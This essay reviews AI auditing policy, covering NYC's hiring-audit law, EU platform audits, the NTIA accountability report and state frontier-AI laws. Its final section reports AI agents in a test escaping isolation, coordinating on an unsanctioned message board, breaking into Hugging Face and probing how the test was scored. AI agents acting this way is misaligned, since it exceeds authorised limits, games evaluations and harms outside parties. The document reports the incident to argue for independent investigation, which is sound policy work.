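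Survey respondents in the field ranked formally accrediting auditors and certifying systems that had passed an audit among their lowest priorities for regulation. Costanza-Chock and colleagues nevertheless recommended formal evaluation of auditors and possibly accreditation. Raji and colleagues favour accreditation through a professional body, with an oversight board that could discipline auditors. They are less supportive of government licensing, because studies of accountants, dentists and teachers give mixed evidence on whether strict licensing improves the work.

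### What financial audits took to mature

Goodman and Trehu hope that AI audits will eventually change technology as much as financial audits changed business. In a September 2022 draft, *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, they called it "fanciful at this stage" to expect the two kinds of audit to work alike.

England first required company audits in the mid-nineteenth century, to protect shareholders from dishonest directors. There was no auditing profession then, and no common rules or training. American accountants started to organise themselves only around 1900. Independent audits became routine after the crash of 1929, when Congress passed laws in 1933 and 1934 requiring public companies to have them. In 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a board to oversee the auditors.

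Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, belonged to a mature profession with detailed rules. It also earned consulting fees from Enron, and Raji and colleagues note that many people blame the accounting failures on its fear of losing the client. Time and professional standards had not removed the conflict of interest, and Congress had to intervene again. AI auditors have a harder job in one respect, because financial auditors check accounts against shared accounting rules, and there is no equivalent for deciding whether a chatbot respects human autonomy.

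### Costs and the limits of auditing

Goodman and Trehu concede several objections, including that an audit can make a worthless product look respectable. Some companies have sold software that they claim can infer personality from a video interview. An auditor might show that it scores men and women equally, but if it cannot measure personality, everyone is still judged by meaningless scores. Checking first whether the tool works would deal with many such cases. It would not help when people object to the use of a tool that does work, such as face recognition that accurately identifies protesters.

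A minimum standard can also become a ceiling. If regulators treat a selection ratio of 80% as a pass, a company at 81% has little reason to improve. Audits also cost money, which is harder on a start-up than on Google, and employees may avoid writing down problems that an auditor could later find. Goodman and Trehu think the benefits of audits may well outweigh these drawbacks, but they do not try to estimate either.

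Raji and colleagues argue that a legal duty to audit will achieve little unless institutions make the auditors independent, give them access and act on what they find. They want a national system for reporting harm, so that auditors know where to look, and a public register with at least a summary of each audit. Goodman and Trehu cite this work and agree with much of it, but they mostly ask lawmakers to define audits better, while Raji and colleagues focus on changing who has power over audits. Later evidence from New York City suggests that clear definitions are not enough.

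### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year. They must publish how the tool's results differ by sex and race, and tell candidates that they use it. Under this law, an employer can publish a terrible result and keep using the tool. Goodman and Trehu, writing before the law took effect, wrongly described it as imposing fines for biased systems.

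For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if it largely decides the outcome or counts for more than any other factor. Employers judge this for themselves. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. The study calls it "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell a violation from a lawful decision not to publish.

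Nearly all the published audits showed selection ratios above 80%. This may be because the tools are fair, but employers with bad results also had good reason to withhold them. The fine for not publishing was at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more.

The published figures are also unreliable. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 audits and found that many of the tools could fall below the 80% mark once missing demographic data were taken into account. Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 men (30%) and 104 of 400 women (26%), so that the ratio of the two rates is 87%. If it also rejected 100 people who had not stated their sex, and all of them were women, the women's rate would drop to about 21% and the ratio to 69%.

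Some tools score candidates instead of giving a yes or no. For these tools, the law's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a statistical critique of the rules, argues that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the tool looks perfectly fair, even if men get all the top scores and the employer interviews only the top ten candidates. The city thus specified part of how audits should be done, but chose a poor measure. It left other parts open, including how auditors get access to the software and interpret the evidence, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes.

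In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found 17 possible problems at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, said the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing.

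Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law may also have discouraged some employers from using hiring software at all. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because the managers who replaced the software may have been more or less biased than it was, and nobody has to audit them.

### Social media platforms and leading AI developers

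The European Union's Digital Services Act is stronger than the New York law in several ways. Article 37 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor cannot have sold the platform related consulting services in the previous year. If the opinion is anything less than positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations and why it rejects any of them. Under Article 42, the platform must publish this report within three months of receiving the audit, a duty Facebook did not have in 2020.

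Goodman and Trehu's main criticism of the draft law still applies to the final one. Platforms must assess the risks they create (Article 34) and reduce them (Article 35). The auditor checks whether the platform has met these duties but does not have to assess the risks from scratch. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, platforms also give auditors the benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance. A diligent auditor can challenge those benchmarks, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor.

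Platforms published the first audits in late 2024, so there has been little time to see whether they change anything. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation opened two years earlier, before any of these audits existed. Article 40 gives approved researchers a separate route to platform data. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that audits by researchers and civil society are vital to European oversight of AI. Such audits could be a useful check on the paid auditors.

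Goodman and Trehu wrote before the release of ChatGPT and had little to say about the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Their four questions still apply to these companies but are harder to answer. An auditor may need to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon, whether thieves could steal it, and whether the company follows its own safety rules when a release date is close. Testing the public chatbot will not reveal most of this.

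In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors with secure access to confidential information verify AI companies' safety and security claims. They define four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Labeling audits by level would make audit-washing harder, because a company could not pass off a short review as a thorough one.

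The levels measure how closely an auditor has looked, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that industry-led standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts. The danger is greater for these models than in hiring, because only a few companies build them and those companies' employees have much of the expertise needed to write the standards.

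## When government should require independent evaluation

Goodman brought the idea for the AI accountability report with her to the NTIA. She told the Technology Policy Institute that she had watched the European Union draft its AI Act, Britain develop an approach to AI assurance and American states start to require audits. She concluded that none of these efforts would hold companies to account without much more infrastructure, and she wanted the project to work out what that infrastructure should be.

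The NTIA published a request for comment on 13 April 2023, with 34 questions about audits, certificates and other ways to check AI systems. According to the introduction to its report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, and an NTIA employee read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organisations. Of the organisations, about 48% were companies or trade associations, 37% advocacy groups and 15% academic or research bodies.

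The comments present the arguments well, but they are a poor measure of public opinion because people chose whether to write in. Many commenters wrote about lost jobs or copyright, although the NTIA's questions were mostly technical. The report mentions jobs briefly and leaves copyright to other agencies. The report states the NTIA's position, and in interviews since then Goodman has spoken only for herself.

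### From a hiring tool to a court

The project started from Goodman's view that accountability exists only where choices have consequences, both rewards for beneficial systems and penalties for harmful ones. She also thought companies should be accountable to everyone their systems affect, including job applicants who never use the software that ranks them.

The NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) turns this idea into an "accountability chain", in which information supports independent evaluation and evaluation leads to consequences. It calls disclosures, documentation, access and evaluations "accountability inputs" because they support accountability but are not enough to create it.

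Suppose a hospital buys software to rank job applicants. The developer documents the training data, what the software predicts and where it performs badly. The developer gives the relevant parts to the hospital, which tells applicants that software will rank them. An outside tester runs several thousand old applications through the software and finds that the software marks down anyone with a career break, most of whom are women. The hospital can cancel the contract, a regulator can investigate, or a rejected applicant can sue with evidence she could not have collected herself.

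The tester may not know where to look if the developer kept no records. If nobody outside the company tests the software, the hospital can rely only on the developer's claims. New York City's hiring law leaves out the last step.

### Eight recommendations

The report's eight recommendations to the federal government fall under guidance, support and regulatory requirements. For guidance, the NTIA wanted agencies to develop basic rules for AI audits and auditors, standard disclosures such as "nutrition labels" for AI systems, and advice on how liability law applies to AI.

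The two recommendations on support mostly concern money and staff. Agencies would invest in test data, computing power and people who can evaluate AI systems, and fund research into testing methods and watermarks. The NTIA also asked Congress to fund the new US AI Safety Institute and establish a National AI Research Resource, which could supply outside evaluators with data and computing power.

The three regulatory recommendations were the most contentious. Agencies should require independent evaluations of high-risk systems "as needed". The government should build expertise on AI risks that cut across industries, and might keep national registers of high-risk uses, harmful incidents and audits. It should also require its suppliers, contractors and grant recipients to adopt sound practices for managing AI.

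### Why voluntary testing may not be enough

The NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) concedes that companies' own tests are currently more mature than outside ones, and that a company has the best access to its own system. But a company may be more forgiving of itself than an outside evaluator would be. IEEE told the agency that letting developers certify their own software was "a clear conflict of interest".

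BSA, a software trade group, warned that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish their internal assessments. The NTIA largely accepted this and recommended a mix of internal and independent evaluation. That seems sensible, because engineers can write frankly about a fault when the assessment won't be published, and an independent evaluator still checks the product.

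The agency thought independent auditors should check whether a system suits its actual use, whether its data are good enough and whether the company has reduced the risks sufficiently. They should also check whether someone senior who did not build the system has the power to challenge it. An audit that tested only selection rates, as in New York, would cover very little of this.

In *Required Evaluations* (2024), the NTIA argues that compulsory evaluation would expose false claims and push companies to test better. One commenter, Farley, thought that without a requirement the market would favour lax audits, as it does among car emissions testers. Farley and Lansang (2025) likewise argue in *AI Auditing* for government-mandated audits by professional auditors.

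The recommendation is much more cautious than this reasoning. According to the NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024), it might not yet be feasible to require audits of all high-risk systems, because there were too few established methods and auditors, so some requirements might need to start later. But the agency also expected requirements to speed up the growth of auditing. Firms won't train many auditors until someone has to hire them, but a law that forces companies to hire auditors too soon will lead to bad audits. New York's experience supports the NTIA's caution. However, the agency set no date or test for when auditing would be ready, so an opponent could ask for delay indefinitely.

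The NTIA's public message was firmer than its report. Alan Davidson, who ran the agency, said the government "ought to require independent audits of the highest risk AI systems", according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). The agency's fact sheet also left out the report's words "as needed".

The NTIA also wanted the government to consider making developers prove their claims before releasing some high-risk systems, such as those in health care and finance. In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission acted against companies selling apps that claimed to detect melanoma from phone pictures of moles. By then people could already have relied on the apps, and a rule requiring proof before release might have protected them. The NTIA did not propose such a rule for AI in general, and Goodman was cautious about approval before sale when she spoke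 to Kraus.

### Who decides what is high risk

Davidson told reporters that high risk would look different in each sector, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024). The NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) acknowledges that it is difficult to call a system high-risk without knowing how someone will use it. It cites draft guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, as a starting point. In it, OMB listed types of AI that it presumed would affect people's rights or safety, and allowed exemptions depending on context.

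The NTIA's *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024) also considers sorting systems by capability rather than by use, which would pick out very different systems. A simple formula that decides who gets a job interview is high-risk because of its use, even though it isn't powerful. A general chatbot is powerful but has no fixed use. If a hospital asks the chatbot to rank applicants, the hospital has created the high-risk use, and the developer may never hear about it. Salesforce, which sells general AI tools to businesses, told the NTIA that the customer was the one who knew the risk of harm to the person affected.

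It would therefore make sense to audit the hospital for discrimination and the chatbot's developer for dangers that don't depend on any one customer, such as help with cyberattacks. The NTIA left the choice of categories to others. Some agencies already had the power to define high-risk systems and require evaluations, while others might need new powers from Congress.

### Access for outside researchers

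How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question. The NTIA says in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that a researcher who suspects discrimination may need only a system's inputs and outputs. Someone studying how criminals could misuse an advanced language model may need far more access. A public chatbot may refuse to help with an attack, but a thief who stole the underlying model could retrain it to comply.

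The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI, therefore told the NTIA that auditors should be able to simulate the access such a thief would have. It also pointed to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places a team inside every major bank in the city. A similar arrangement would give AI auditors much more insight than an annual visit, though bank supervisors have legal powers that a private AI auditor lacks.

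The NTIA identified three risks of opening AI systems to outsiders. Companies might sue researchers for breaching copyright or terms of service, so several commenters wanted legal protection for good-faith research. Trade secrets and security controls could leak, though remote access makes this less likely. Evaluators might also expose personal data, such as the loan records they need in order to test a bank's software for bias. They can reduce this risk by collecting less data and disguising identities.

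The agency thought someone should vet researchers before they get sensitive access, but did not decide who. The choice matters because a company that does its own vetting can turn away its critics.

### Who pays for the harm

The report is vaguest on liability, which the NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) describes as largely beyond the report's scope and leaves to courts, agencies and legislatures. If the rejected applicant sues, the hospital may blame the developer, the developer may blame how the hospital used the software, and both may point out that an auditor approved the software. The NTIA asked how to divide responsibility among them, and whether an auditor should be accountable to the public as well as to its client. Anthropic argued that holding model developers solely responsible for every harm could hinder progress. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wanted developers,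 deployers and auditors to share liability.

Existing law can impose serious consequences. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy algorithms they built with unlawfully obtained data. But regulators and victims first have to discover what happened, and the NTIA expected better records and independent tests to help them do that.

### "Auditors and lawyers"

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had opposed the project from the start. Its analyst Hodan Omaar rejected the "false premise that AI is fundamentally dangerous" in *Biden Administration Should Avoid Pursuing Precautionary Rules for AI* (2023). In *NTIA's AI Stance Shows a Worrying Tilt Toward Favoring Regulation*, she called the finished report "a mixed bag", welcoming the guidance and support but not the regulation. She wanted businesses to hire more AI developers and engineers, and "not divert those resources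 to hiring more auditors and lawyers". She considered voluntary frameworks "more adaptable, dynamic, and effective".

The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023) had similarly complained that the request for comment overlooked the market, in which companies already buy audits to attract customers. This argument is convincing when the customer suffers from a bad product. For example, a hospital will soon replace scheduling software that leaves wards without nurses. But the applicants that hiring software wrongly rejects are not the developer's customers, and the hospital may never find out that it lost good candidates.

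The US Chamber of Commerce put the price of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group, another commenter, called such costs modest compared with the cost of developing AI. Both could be right, depending on the size of the company. The NTIA replied that costs "can be managed". It suggested shared standards, help with compliance, and a technique called structured transparency, which lets an auditor run specific queries on a dataset without obtaining all of it. These ideas are reasonable, but the agency did not estimate how much they would save.

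Several industry groups argued that audits were not ready. HRPA, an association of human resources executives, said that mature and accepted standards for evaluating bias did not yet exist, and it opposed requiring outside audits in employment for now. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, called third-party audits "immature as a mechanism to detect or mitigate adverse bias". The NTIA offered little in response beyond phasing in the requirements, and later evidence from New York suggests that these critics were at least partly right.

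Some companies, however, supported mandates. The NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) records that OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments on testing before release, while Anthropic recommended making adversarial testing compulsory. BSA supported compulsory impact assessments if companies could do their own. The accounting firm PwC wanted companies to disclose any outside assurance they had obtained, or explain that they had done no accountability work. This is an inexpensive way to expose companies that do nothing, though PwC sells audits and stood to benefit.

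### Critics who wanted more

Other commenters feared that audits would take the place of real limits on AI. Researchers at Boston University and the University of Chicago wanted "substantive, non-negotiable obligations" on how companies build and use AI systems. The Cordell Institute, a research centre at Washington University in St. Louis, warned against "AI half-measures", such as transparency rules and bias checks that don't make people liable for the harm they cause. The advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC argued that rules relying mainly on audits tend to strengthen the largest companies and burden small ones.

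These critics wrote before the NTIA published its report, but most of their criticism applies to it. The agency agreed that audits could not replace liability rules or government inspections. Yet it recommended no outright bans and left the hardest decisions about liability to others.

After the NTIA published its report, Serena Oduro of the research group Data & Society told Nextgov (*NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability*) that "technical solutions alone will not produce accountability". She also wanted social science and public involvement. The NTIA's list of audit questions includes whether a company consulted workers and communities, but a company could consult them and then ignore what they said.

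### Federal policy after the report

A month after the report came out, Goodman said she could not claim "direct causation" but was glad to see some of its ideas in Congress, including a bill to fund public datasets and computing power. The government moved fastest on the recommendation about contracting. In 2024, OMB told agencies to test AI that affected rights or safety and to demand risk assessments from vendors. Goodman calls this "procurement as policy". If a customer as large as the federal government insists on testing, vendors may also test the products they sell to everyone else, without Congress having to pass a law.

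President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and then, on 23 January 2025, signed a new one that directed OMB to rewrite its guidance (Akin Gump, *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, 2025). That April, OMB issued a new memo on how agencies use AI and another on how they buy it.

Goodman (2025), in *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, wrote that the purchasing memo "all but erases" Biden's version. The new memo no longer required agencies to follow NIST's risk framework when buying AI, or to seek watermarks and other provenance markers from vendors of generative AI. She liked one change, a push for open models and interchangeable parts, which would make it harder for a vendor to lock the government into its product. But she expected federal demand to stop driving the development of AI testing methods and standards, which she considered badly needed. This would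 also undermine the NTIA's plan to phase in audits as the field matured.

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* takes a more favourable view. The memo on AI use, which Goodman's article does not discuss, still directs agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact AI", according to MeriTalk. Goodman notes that the purchasing memo tells agencies to warn vendors of extra transparency and assessment requirements for such systems. Her criticism is fair for purchasing, where the government gave up much of its influence over the market, but agencies still had to check their high-impact AI.

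### State laws and an investigation at OpenAI

State legislatures have imposed duties on the companies that build the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

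Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. The NTIA had suggested a similar delay, but there is no evidence that its report influenced the state. All three laws are aimed at powerful models, so they would not require an audit of the hospital's hiring software.

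Miles Brundage, who proposed the levels of assurance for frontier audits, discussed the weaknesses of the California and New York laws in Scaling Laws' *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (2026). The institute he leads wants auditors to examine the whole company instead of one model at a time. A model can pass its tests even if the company that built it fails to protect it from theft.

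An incident at OpenAI shows what outside investigators can add. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an evaluation group, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face could study the break-in from its own side, but METR needed evidence from inside OpenAI to establish how and why the agents had coordinated.

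California's law required companies to report serious incidents but not to let outsiders investigate them. In November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).
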